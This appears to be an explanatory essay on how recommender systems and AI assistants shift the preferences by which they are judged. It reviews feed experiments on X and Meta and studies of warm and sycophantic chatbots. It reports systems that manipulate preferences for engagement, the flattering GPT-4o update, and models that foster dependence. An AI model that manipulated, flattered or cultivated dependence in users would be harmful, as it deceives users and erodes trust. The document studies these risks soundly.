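# Discounting preferences that an AI system shaped before serving or aggregating them

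## How a system can shape the preferences it is judged by

Recommender systems, the software that picks which videos, posts or products a person sees next, learn from what people click, watch and buy. AI assistants such as ChatGPT learn from people's ratings of their answers. Both also influence what people want, so the clicks and ratings by which a company judges its system may come from wants that the system helped to create. A preference is what a person wants or ranks higher; a click, a rating or a vote is only a record of it. Discounting a preference means giving it less weight than it would normally get, down to none at all. (Economists use the same word for valuing the future less than the present, which is a different matter.)

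*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) gives the example of a casual listener who becomes an obsessed fan over a single weekend of YouTube recommendations. On Friday, the feed might put two of a band's videos near the top. The listener, who has no strong feelings about the band, plays one, and the feed offers more. By Sunday night, the listener genuinely likes the band and is searching for concert recordings without any prompting. The platform logs those hours of viewing and trains the next version of its recommender on them. That version offers the band more often, both to this listener and to people with similar histories.

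*Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes the cycle in general terms. Recommenders are trained on users' choices and influence their next choices, which are then used in the next round of training. Librarians, friends and television advertisements have long influenced choices too. According to the paper, recommenders differ partly because they work faster and reach more people, and partly because they record what people choose and learn from it.

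### Serving people or making them easier to please

Suppose the fan reports being delighted with the feed. Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* that, after enough interaction, nobody can tell whether the system is doing a really good job or has changed its users so that it appears to.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) represents a user's preferences as a list of numbers $u$, one for each feature that content can have, and an item of content as a matching list $x$. The item's value to the user is $u^T x$, the sum of each preference multiplied by the matching feature. Suppose a user's preference is 0.8 for cooking and 0.4 for football. A feed that shows only football scores 0.4 per item. It can raise that to 0.8 either by switching to cooking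 or by showing football until the user's preference for football reaches 0.8. Engagement per item is the same either way, but by the user's original preferences, the all-football feed still delivers 0.4.

Carroll and colleagues point out that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, because more content exists for them or because a strong taste produces more engagement than a lukewarm one. Training a system to maximize engagement over a long period can therefore favor moving users toward those preferences. The usual scores would not show this shift, because even a system that completely overwrote a user's preferences would count as performing well as long as the user stayed engaged.

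Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and a coauthor of that paper, makes the stronger claim in his book *Human Compatible* that the way to maximize clicks is to change users' preferences until the users become more predictable. A forum post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, quotes the passage and fairly calls the claim bold and surprising. Russell's argument concerns which strategy would maximize clicks, and it leaves open whether any real platform's system has learned that strategy. Carroll and colleagues conceded in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence of this kind occurs in practice. The concern also applies to systems that don't plan ahead. In a theoretical model that Pedreschi and colleagues review, a recommender with perfect accuracy makes users' interests degenerate quickly, and adding randomness to users' choices or enlarging the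 pool of items slows this.

### How recommenders and assistants learn from people

The social network X, formerly Twitter, first published code for its recommender in 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* explained the core formula. For each post, models use records of past behavior to estimate the probability that the user will take each of several actions, such as liking it or replying. The post's score is the weighted sum of these probabilities, $\sum_a w_a P(a)$, and posts with higher scores go higher in the feed. The code that X released in January 2026 still ranks posts by predicted engagement, and according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* it uses a large neural network in place of features that engineers chose by hand. The core formula does not include the user's considered opinion of the feed. Companies could ask for it, but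 *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) reports that the industry has largely dropped systems that include users' explicit ratings, because they predict behavior less well.

Assistants go through a longer process. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lays out the steps: the company takes a model already trained on large amounts of data, fine-tunes it on examples of ideal responses, and then has it write responses to prompts, scores them, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores derive from human judgments. Typically people compare two responses and pick one, and a reward model, a learned scoring function, is fitted to their picks. The standard assumption is that the chance of picking response $y$ over $y'$ depends on how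 much more the person values it:

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(u(y) - u(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{e^a}{1+e^a}.$$

Equal values give a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. The $u$ in this formula does not change over time. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) observe in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that aligning a system with human rewards in this way treats preferences as static, and that it is unclear what alignment means once they change.

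According to OpenAI's account, in April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, with several changes that included a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Small-scale tests suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive user signals. Three days later, the company began withdrawing it because it flattered people, validated their doubts and fueled their anger. The episode shows that a developer can mistake users' approval for good service. It doesn't show that the update created a new preference, since users may always have enjoyed agreement and the update may have exploited that.

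*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) suggests that an assistant can change the preference itself. In its experiments, people who had shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. They made this choice right after the conversation, so the effect might have been brief, but a company that measured return visits would have counted it as a success.

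The loop can also be fast. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, turns users' responses into reward signals and ships a new version of its model as often as every five hours. They argue that if the reward captures what users want, raising it "by definition, leads to a better model." That follows only if what users want does not change as the reward rises. Programmers have an outside check, because they can see whether the code runs, but someone asking an assistant for advice about a marriage has no check that firm.

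### Four changes that leave the same record

The log shows only that the music listener played the band more often. Carroll and colleagues write that a change in displayed content can affect behavior, mood, beliefs and preferences, and any of these could account for the extra plays. Perhaps only the listener's behavior changed, because the band was at the top of the screen and they would have been as happy with anything else. They may have learned that the singer also wrote an album they have loved for years, in which case their beliefs changed but their taste didn't. Perhaps they were in a low mood over a bad weekend, and the sad songs suited them for a few days. Or their preferences may have changed, so that they now want this music for its own sake and would look for it on another platform.

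Only the last of these, a changed want, is a preference shift. It is an induced preference shift if it would not have happened without the system's actions. Analysts can correct for screen position if they suspect it drove the clicks, check whether a new belief is true, and wait for a mood to pass. None of these remedies determines how much a changed want should count.

Records can drift even when nobody's wants have changed. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a simulation of predictive policing in which officers went each day to the districts with the highest predicted crime, found crime there, and fed their reports back into the predictions. Over time, the simulated distribution of crime became unrealistic compared with historical data. A log of clicks can drift in the same way. Researchers usually get data that show what users chose at one step but not what the system had recommended the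 step before, and platforms do not disclose how often they retrain.

Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann showing that behavior alone, without normative assumptions, is not enough to work out both what a person prefers and how rationally they pursue it. A weekend of binge-watching, for example, could come from someone who wanted to watch and acted sensibly, or from someone who would rather have slept but acted against that preference.

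The four categories are hard to keep separate. Franklin and colleagues define preference as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that produces a sense of liking or disliking. This definition counts emotional reactions as preferences, so it no longer separates mood from preference. Anyone deciding what to discount needs a narrower definition, since a passing irritation is little reason to give a person's settled wants less weight. But Franklin and colleagues are right that behavior and preference cause each other. Kanwal and Tran review experiments in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. So a nudge that at first changes only behavior may later change a preference. Asking people what they prefer isn't a neutral test either. Ashton and Franklin cite a study in which experimenters secretly altered participants'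 recorded answers, and participants often changed their views to match.

Franklin and colleagues call for a joint effort across psychology, economics, computer science, philosophy and law, which they name "Preference Science." Behavioral science had good models of how to change what people do, and its practitioners defended their methods by saying that they only influenced behavior and left every option open. That defense is incomplete if new behavior leads to new preferences. Franklin and colleagues want experiments to treat preference as the main thing to measure, and society to separate acceptable preference change from manipulation. They also think that people's preferences about their own preferences, and about how those preferences form, should help determine where the line falls.

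### Where a discount applies

A discount is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a preference's normal weight. A company training a system to serve one person can apply discounts to particular records. For example, it can count a thumbs-up at half strength if it suspects that the user gave it out of a taste for flattery that the assistant cultivated. If the company discounts a preference by mistake, it serves the person less well, as when a listener who truly loves a band hears less of it.

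The other place a preference can be discounted is aggregation, which combines many people's preferences into one decision, ranking or reward model. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, write the combined utility as a weighted sum, $\bar{u} = \sum_n w_n u_n$, where $u_n$ is the utility of person $n$ and the weights $w_n$ add up to 1. With three people, each normally has a weight of one third. If one person's weight is halved and all three are rescaled to add up to 1, the weights become 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The other two people gain influence over a decision that affects everybody, and the discounted person loses it, which is a much more serious loss than a music recommendation.

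With assistants, the two places overlap because RLHF pools comparisons from many people to train a single model. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the training of modern language models as fundamentally preference aggregation. So a developer who discounts a rating in training is also discounting something like a vote. Pooling offers little protection against shaped preferences, because individual quirks cancel out only if they point in different directions, and a system with millions of users may push them all the same way. *Social Physics* (2026) reports a "diversity paradox" for recommenders, in which each person's choices become more varied while the variety across the whole population shrinks.

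The idea of leaving some preferences out of social decisions is much older than recommender systems. The economist John Harsanyi held that social utility should rest on what people would want if they had the relevant facts and reasoned well, and he excluded malice and sadism outright. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he also sets aside "spurious" preferences, which come from compulsion or self-deception. The political philosopher Robert Goodin argues in *Laundering preferences* (1995) that, because preferences are more than bare rankings, society should see whether it can clean up the "dirty" ones before it discards them or relies on rights to protect their victims. Segal and Zhou's *Aggregating Wrong Preferences* (2026) offers two methods for groups whose members refuse to have their preferences combined with ones they consider wrong.

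In most of these cases the problem is what the preference is for, or the person's own ignorance or compulsion, and whoever counts the preferences didn't cause it. A company that counts preferences its own product shaped did help cause them, and it profits if they count in full. It could also abuse the power to discount, by dismissing unwelcome opinions as artifacts of its own influence. The shaped preferences may also be harmless. Nothing is wrong with loving a band, so a filter based only on content would let the listener's new taste through, and any objection has to be about how the taste arose. Yet teachers, parents and friends shape preferences too, and Kanwal and Tran even argue that all preferences form through interaction of some kind. Whether facts about origin can settle which preferences count is therefore a hard question, and it comes up in all the practical ones.

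Whoever sets the weights first needs to know whether the system shifted people's preferences, and the evidence on recommenders differs in kind from the evidence on assistants. If shifts are likely, the next question is whether the developer can estimate and penalize them before release, or train the system so that it gains nothing by causing them. Some preferences will shift anyway, so someone has to decide whether to judge the system by the preferences a user had at sign-up, has now, or would have had without it. They also have to decide whether to discount a preference because of how it came about, or only if the person would disown it after facing all the relevant facts, as in a test that the philosopher Richard Brandt devised. Those decisions then have to be turned into weights on training data or votes. After enough years of living with these systems, people may have no unshaped preferences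 left to use as a baseline.

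## Establishing that a recommender changed what people want

Saying that YouTube gave a listener a new taste means comparing that listener after a weekend of recommendations with the same listener after a weekend without them. Nobody can observe both, so researchers compare groups. If they assign people to different feeds at random, the groups start out alike on average, and any later difference comes from the feeds or from chance. Researchers also have to measure preferences outside the system, for example in a survey or through choices on another service, because the feed affects what people can easily choose inside it. They should measure again some time after the exposure ends, when any passing mood has faded.

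### Why engagement logs are not enough

Someone who watches a lot of gun-rights videos may have favored gun rights all along, so even a large viewing log doesn't by itself show that the videos persuaded them. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* that observational studies often confuse the persuasiveness of content with the choices of people who already believed its message.

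Random assignment removes that problem, but a change in clicks still isn't necessarily a change in preferences. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week experiment at Netflix with eight groups of about a million users each. For each group, Netflix replaced some of the titles it would have recommended with titles from one category, such as films or unscripted shows. Groups that large let analysts estimate precisely how recommendations affect viewing. But analysts still can't tell whether a subscriber who watched more reality shows during the experiment came to want them more or watched them only because they appeared first.

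Even if the new behavior lasts, people's wants may not have changed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a randomized experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign to promote social good. The campaign raised engagement, and engagement stayed higher after it ended. The paper attributes much of the lasting effect to the recommender, which had learned from users' behavior during the campaign and changed the mix of categories in their feeds.

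### Switching X's feed on and off

The best evidence that a working recommender changed people's attitudes comes from an experiment on X in the summer of 2023. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran it without the company's cooperation and reported it in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). X let users choose between a chronological feed, which showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first, and an algorithmic feed, which reordered those posts and added others from accounts they didn't follow. The pollster YouGov recruited US adults who used X at least several times a month, surveyed them, and paid them to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey, 4,965 completed the second.

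Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, which was X's default, and 24% used the chronological one. Random assignment therefore created two experiments at once, one on switching the algorithm on and one on switching it off. Gauthier and colleagues estimated both with a single equation, here in slightly simpler notation:

$$Y_i = \alpha + \beta_1 C_i A_i + \beta_2 (1-C_i)(1-A_i) + \beta_3 (1-C_i) + X_i'\Gamma + \varepsilon_i$$

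$Y_i$ is person $i$'s attitude in the second survey. $C_i$ is 1 for someone who started on the chronological feed and 0 otherwise, $A_i$ is 1 for someone assigned to the algorithmic feed and 0 otherwise, $X_i$ holds background characteristics such as age and party, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the unexplained variation. $\beta_1$ is the effect of switching the algorithm on, found by comparing people who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed with people who stayed on the chronological feed. $\beta_2$ is the effect of switching it off, and $\beta_3$ accounts for any difference between the two starting groups.

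The simple differences between groups, in percentage points, were as follows.

| Outcome in the second survey | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritized issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not hold a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
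| Followed any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Every difference in the "on" column is statistically significant at the 5% level, and none in the "off" column is. Switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction on an index that combined all the questions about policy and current events. That would move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 55th. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or their affective polarization, the gap between how warmly they feel toward their own party and toward the other one.

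The effects are small, and the estimates for switching on are imprecise because only about 1,200 participants started on the chronological feed. The 4.7-point change in policy priorities could plausibly be as small as 0.7 or as large as 8.7. That result is still the most relevant to discounting preferences. Participants ranked policy areas by importance, which is close to stating a preference, whereas a view about a criminal investigation is partly a belief about the facts.

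Gauthier and colleagues also looked for the mechanism. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. The algorithmic feed had a larger share of conservative posts than the chronological one (17.1% vs. 14.6%), a larger share of posts from political activists (27.3% vs. 21.5%), and a smaller share from news organizations (11.3% vs. 26.7%). People who moved to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. People who moved off it kept following the accounts they had already chosen, so they kept receiving those accounts' posts. By the end, the chronological feeds of people whom the experiment had put on the algorithmic feed contained, or would have contained, 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

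This may explain why switching the algorithm off did so little. If a first period on the algorithmic feed permanently moved everyone by 0.12 standard deviations, a researcher who later took half of them off it would find both halves still at 0.12 and measure a difference of zero. The experiment would miss the feed's effect because the comparison group had changed too. The sample was large enough to show a full reversal clearly, since about three times as many participants started on the algorithmic feed as on the chronological one. On the combined index, switching off had an estimated effect of 0.017 standard deviations, still in the conservative direction, and the published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.04.

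Nature Asia's press release *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) goes further and states that the effects persist even after users return to a chronological feed. The experiment didn't test that, because people who switched to the algorithm answered the second survey while still using it, and nobody surveyed them again after they went back. The people who switched off the algorithm were a different group, and their views before they first used it are unknown. The groups may also have differed in temperament, because using the chronological feed took an active choice. Gauthier and colleagues got similar results after reweighting the groups to match on age, education and other characteristics, but they acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could explain part of the asymmetry.

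A direct test would put chronological users on the algorithm for seven weeks, return them to their old feed, and survey them a few months later. But they would still see posts from the accounts they had started following while on the algorithm. If their new opinions persisted, they might have become the participants' own, or those posts might be sustaining them. To tell which, researchers would also have to restore some participants' original lists of followed accounts. This matters for discounting because an opinion that disappears within weeks of unfollowing a few activists is a weaker guide to what a person wants than one that survives.

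The shift could have happened without anyone at X intending it. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi says it may be a by-product of ranking by engagement, because the posts that drew the most engagement at that time and place happened to be more conservative. The same kind of ranking could move users the other way on a platform with a different supply of posts.

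### The null results on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube

Until the X experiment, the best-known field evidence pointed to no effect. During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved a random sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithm to a chronological feed for three months (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (Princeton SPIA, 2023), an announcement from Guess's university. Users on the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. Their polarization, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

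Two companion experiments had similar results. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers cut 23,377 users' exposure to politically like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on eight attitudes they had specified in advance. Another team removed reshared posts from people's feeds and found that these users knew less about the news but were no less polarized.

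All of these experiments took something away from existing users. They are good evidence that switching to a chronological feed for three months does little to change political attitudes, which counts against a popular remedy. They are much weaker evidence that the algorithm never had an effect, because any shift before the experiment began would have been present in both groups. Gauthier and colleagues note that a 2018 experiment in which people left Facebook did reduce polarization, and leaving also cuts people off from the accounts they follow. In a similar experiment in 2020, support for Trump dropped, but the result did not meet the threshold the researchers had set beforehand.

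It is also unclear how typical the algorithmic feed in the comparison was. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta, which owns both platforms, made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm around the election to limit misinformation. The changes fell within the study period, so the control group's feed changed partway through. Using separate data, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24%. They mainly question the study's finding about misinformation, but the same problem applies to its findings about attitudes, because for some of those three months the chronological feed was compared with an unusually cautious version of the algorithm.

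The YouTube experiments by Liu and colleagues added exposure instead of removing it, but only briefly. They recruited 8,883 people for four studies and built a site that looked like YouTube. In the first three studies, participants watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations. For some participants, three of the four shared the slant of the video they had just seen, and for others, two did. Participants watched up to five videos over an average of 23 minutes and answered policy questions about a week before watching and again immediately afterward.

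Conservatives with the slanted recommendations chose a share of liberal videos 12 percentage points lower than conservatives with the balanced ones. Liu and colleagues calculate that people picking at random would have produced about the same difference, because the slanted list had fewer liberal videos. In a log, though, the difference would look like a move to the right. Opinions barely moved. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), two subgroups in one study shifted by 0.03 and 0.05, and nearly all the other estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The studies were large enough to detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04 reliably. In the fourth study, participants watched a fixed series of videos, and those whose series grew more extreme shifted no more than those whose series didn't.

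These results are strong evidence that a single evening of slanted recommendations doesn't transform most people's political views. They don't contradict the X result, which came from seven weeks of ordinary use, during which people could follow new accounts. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from months or years of exposure, or effects on a small, susceptible minority.

Researchers have also tried changing what an algorithm favors while leaving it on. In a 10-day experiment with 1,256 users of X, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2024) used a language model to find posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, then reordered people's feeds. Moving such posts down reduced affective polarization by about 2 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Stray, Baker and colleagues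 (*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X for six months and found a reduction of 1.5 degrees, or about 0.03 standard deviations. For comparison, they estimate that US polarization has risen by an average of 0.6 degrees a year over recent decades. So affective polarization responds a little when researchers choose posts with that aim, even though it didn't change in the earlier X experiment when the algorithm was switched on or off. Stray and colleagues measured polarization while the altered rankings were still running, so their result doesn't show whether the reduction would last after they ended.

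### From average opinions to one person's tastes

Most of this research is about politics, and political attitudes are a poor proxy for tastes. Party, family and years of news have already shaped people's political opinions when they join a platform, whereas a listener may have no strong feelings about a band before a recommender suggests it. Recommendations might move tastes more easily than political opinions, but the political experiments can't confirm this.

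Older laboratory experiments did study tastes, but recorded them as ratings. In 2003, Dan Cosley and colleagues asked users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, to rerate some films. The researchers showed predicted ratings next to some of the films, deliberately set too high or too low, and the new ratings moved toward them. Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues reported in 2013 that false predictions also shifted people's ratings of a television show they had just watched. This effect, which psychologists call anchoring, distorts the ratings that a recommender learns from, but it is less clear whether it changes what people want. Someone who gives a film four stars instead of three because the screen suggested four may be no more eager to see it again. To find out, the researchers would have had to offer people a choice of films some weeks later, without showing predictions.

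Netflix or Spotify could run the equivalent test today. They could promote a genre to a random group of subscribers for a month but not to a control group, return everyone to the same recommendations, and later offer both groups free tickets or albums from another company. If the promotion had given the first group a taste for the genre, they would choose it more often than the control group, even without recommendations to prompt them.

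That would still yield only an average, while a discount has to be applied to individual users. An average shift of 0.12 standard deviations could mean that everyone moved slightly, or that 12% of people moved by a full standard deviation and the rest not at all. In the X experiment, Republicans and independents seem to have accounted for most of the change, although the sample was too small to be sure. Among people who started on the chronological feed, about 25% of those switched to the algorithmic feed said the Trump investigations were unacceptable, compared with about 20% of those who stayed. If the algorithm moved nobody in the opposite direction, roughly one in five of the people who held that view on the algorithmic feed held it because of the feed, but the experiment can't identify which ones. A company that discounted the view by a fifth for everybody would give too little weight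 to the people who would have held it anyway and far too much to those who held it because of the feed. To do better, it would need a model of how each user's preferences respond to what they see, and researchers have so far tested such models mainly on simulated users.

The recommender can also influence the comparison group. Researchers randomly keep a holdout group away from a system to show what preferences would have been without it, but members of that group have friends who still use the system. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, lists this among the possible reasons for the null result, since people on the chronological feed often saw posts from friends whose own feeds the algorithm still ranked. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* raises a related possibility, that ranking changes what people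 post because they learn what gets attention. Everyone then sees the altered posts, whichever feed they use. If a platform shifted a whole country's opinions by 10 points through conversation and imitation, and its feed moved each user by a further 2, an experiment that randomized individuals would measure only the 2-point effect.

Companies' tests have a version of this flaw. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) explains that a company usually tries a new recommender on a small share of users while the old one serves everyone else. The old system still shapes what is popular, what creators make and the data used to train later models, so the measured effect can differ from the effect of a full launch. Stray and colleagues expect their rankings would reduce polarization more if a platform used them for everyone, partly because creators would adapt.

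Researchers could limit the spillover by randomizing whole towns or networks of friends instead of individuals. That requires far more participants and usually the platform's cooperation. In a country where most people have used recommenders for years, recommenders would also have already shaped preferences even in the control towns.

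## Establishing that an assistant changed what people want

Assistants are easier to experiment on than recommenders. A researcher can rent a language model and randomly assign people to versions that behave differently, without a platform's cooperation. Because each person talks to the model in private, participants are also less likely to be affected by what their friends were shown. But most of these experiments compare one assistant with another. They can show that a flattering model changed people more than a neutral one did, but usually not how the same people would have turned out with no assistant. Few last longer than a month, and researchers rarely follow up with participants after the conversations end.

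### Wanting an assistant more while liking it less

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it out or keep it going. The two usually rise and fall together, but wanting can persist after liking fades, as when a gambler keeps returning to slot machines that are no longer fun. Usage logs mostly record wanting, since they show that someone opens an app every night but not whether the person enjoys it.

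Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether an assistant can separate the two. They ran two randomized trials with UK adults. In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a version of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey after a month without the model.

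The researchers made the model warmer or colder with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's internal activations as it processes text. If $h$ is the activations at one layer and $v$ is the vector, the steered model continues its computation from $h + \lambda v$ instead of $h$. Kirk and colleagues had trained $v$ so that adding it made friendly, relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made them less likely. They used five values of $\lambda$ from −1 to 1. The warmest version's replies included jokes, expressions of feeling and claims to experiences of its own, while the coldest version's replies were formal and impersonal. The researchers separately randomized whether each participant discussed personal matters or British policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations.

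To measure liking, Kirk and colleagues had participants rate from 0 to 100 how likeable and how engaging the model was after each conversation. To measure wanting, they had participants rate every Friday how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, which the study calls separation distress.

In the first session, people found the warm versions ($\lambda$ above 0) 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people finding the cold versions more engaging over time. Separation distress was 6 points higher on average with the warm versions. It rose by about 2 points a week across the whole trial, and it rose faster with warmer models. Much of that rise came in the final week,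 when participants were about to lose access.

Kirk and colleagues then fitted a trend to each person's ratings and sorted people by its direction.

| | Wanted the AI more over time | Wanted the AI less over time |
|---|---|---|
| Liked it more over time | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liked it less over time | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23.0% who came to want the AI more while liking it less include people who used the cold versions, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of warmth. Kirk and colleagues estimated that effect by comparing the groups, and found that one additional person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. When they compared people who discussed personal matters with a warm model to people who discussed politics with a cold one, they found one additional person for every 11. The sorting also doesn't account for how steep each trend was, so someone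 whose enjoyment fell by a point can be grouped with someone who came to find the sessions tedious.

Participants' estimates of how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future are a better measure of a changed preference than their sadness that the conversations were over. Sadness is not quite the same as wanting more conversations, and the question about future companionship wasn't about the particular model they had used. After four weeks, users of the warm versions scored almost 6 points higher on this question than users of the cold ones, adjusting for their answers before the trial. In the single-session trial, the difference a month later was 1.3 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Creating this want seems to take repeated use. But the four-week group answered on their last day with the model, so the trial doesn't show whether the want would have survived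 a month's break.

The largest effects came at $\lambda = 0.5$, because people found the warmest version somewhat off-putting. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was about as warm as their model at $\lambda = 0.3$, fairly close to the most influential setting.

Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, the kind developers usually train on, systematically overestimate people's long-term approval of relationship-seeking behavior. Their data support this for engagingness, where the advantage in a single session was almost three times as large as the one that remained after a month. People still found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging at the end, however. These versions had no detectable advantage in helpfulness at any stage, and using them for a month did not measurably improve people's emotional or social health.

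### A shift in values that faded by the next task

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested a much weaker intervention than a month with a model that tries to befriend its users. They asked 200 US adults to write advice to strangers about three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner likes the current city. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had instructed each model to act as a "thinking partner" that never recommended an action or promoted a value. The other 50 read a fixed, AI-written summary of the considerations already in the dilemma. Nobody used AI for the first and third dilemmas.

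After each piece of advice, participants completed part of a standard questionnaire about their values, rating on a six-point scale how much they resembled various described people. Rahman and colleagues averaged the answers about personal values, such as achievement and independence, and subtracted the average for social values, such as tradition and concern for others. The effect of a conversation is then the change in this personal-focus score among people who chatted, minus the change among people who only read:

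$$\tau = (\text{chat}_2 - \text{chat}_1) - (\text{read}_2 - \text{read}_1)$$

The subscripts give the dilemma after which people answered. The effect was 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini. In standard deviations, these effects ($d$) were 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37. After the third dilemma, the same comparison gave effects between −0.06 and 0.08, none of them statistically significant. The shift therefore appeared and disappeared within a typical session, which lasted about half an hour.

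Rahman and colleagues interpret this to mean that different values became active while people were thinking about the dilemma, but that their deeper ranking of values, which usually changes over years, stayed the same. The quick return fits that interpretation. The conversation may not have been necessary, because people who chatted spent about four minutes longer on the second dilemma than people who read, and the extra thinking time could have had the same effect.

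Participants wrote their advice while the shift lasted, so a survey at that moment would have recorded their temporary priorities as settled ones. Users' opinions of the assistant would not have revealed the shift either. People rated all three models favorably, and their ratings did not significantly predict how far their values had moved, although 150 people may have been too few to detect a modest relationship.

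Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgments did so in five minutes, and the change lasted two weeks. Neutral chats had no such effect. Participants found the persuasive chatbot about as likable and convincing as the neutral one.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Commercial assistants don't normally have instructions to persuade, but they lean toward agreeing with the user. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for excessive agreement, flattery or validation. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom a Reddit forum had judged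 to be in the wrong, and read a reply that sided with either that person or the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. According to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the chatbot's instructions were either to treat the user's behavior as justified or to treat it as unjustified.

After the live chat, users of the flattering version rated themselves 25% more in the right than users of the critical version did, and were 10% less willing to apologize, make amends or change their ways. In the imagined conflicts, where people had less at stake and no memories of their own to draw on, willingness to repair the relationship was 28% and 21% lower. Live chat participants also rated the flattering chatbot's answers 9% higher than the critical one's, trusted it 8% to 9% more, and were 13% more willing to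 use it again.

Some of this is a change in belief. Once a chatbot has persuaded people that they did nothing wrong, they have less reason to apologize, even if they value the friendship as much as before. The comparison also mixes two influences, since one chatbot encouraged people to defend themselves and the other discouraged it. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot because participants tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. They asked their questions right after the conversation, so the study can't show how many participants had apologized a week later.

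Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, built a neutral chatbot by using a second model to remove affirming language from the first model's replies. In a test with 1,099 people, one conversation with a flattering chatbot did not make users blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one conversation with the neutral chatbot did. Blaming someone and refusing to apologize are different outcomes, but the result suggests the critical chatbot may account for part of the gap Cheng and colleagues found.

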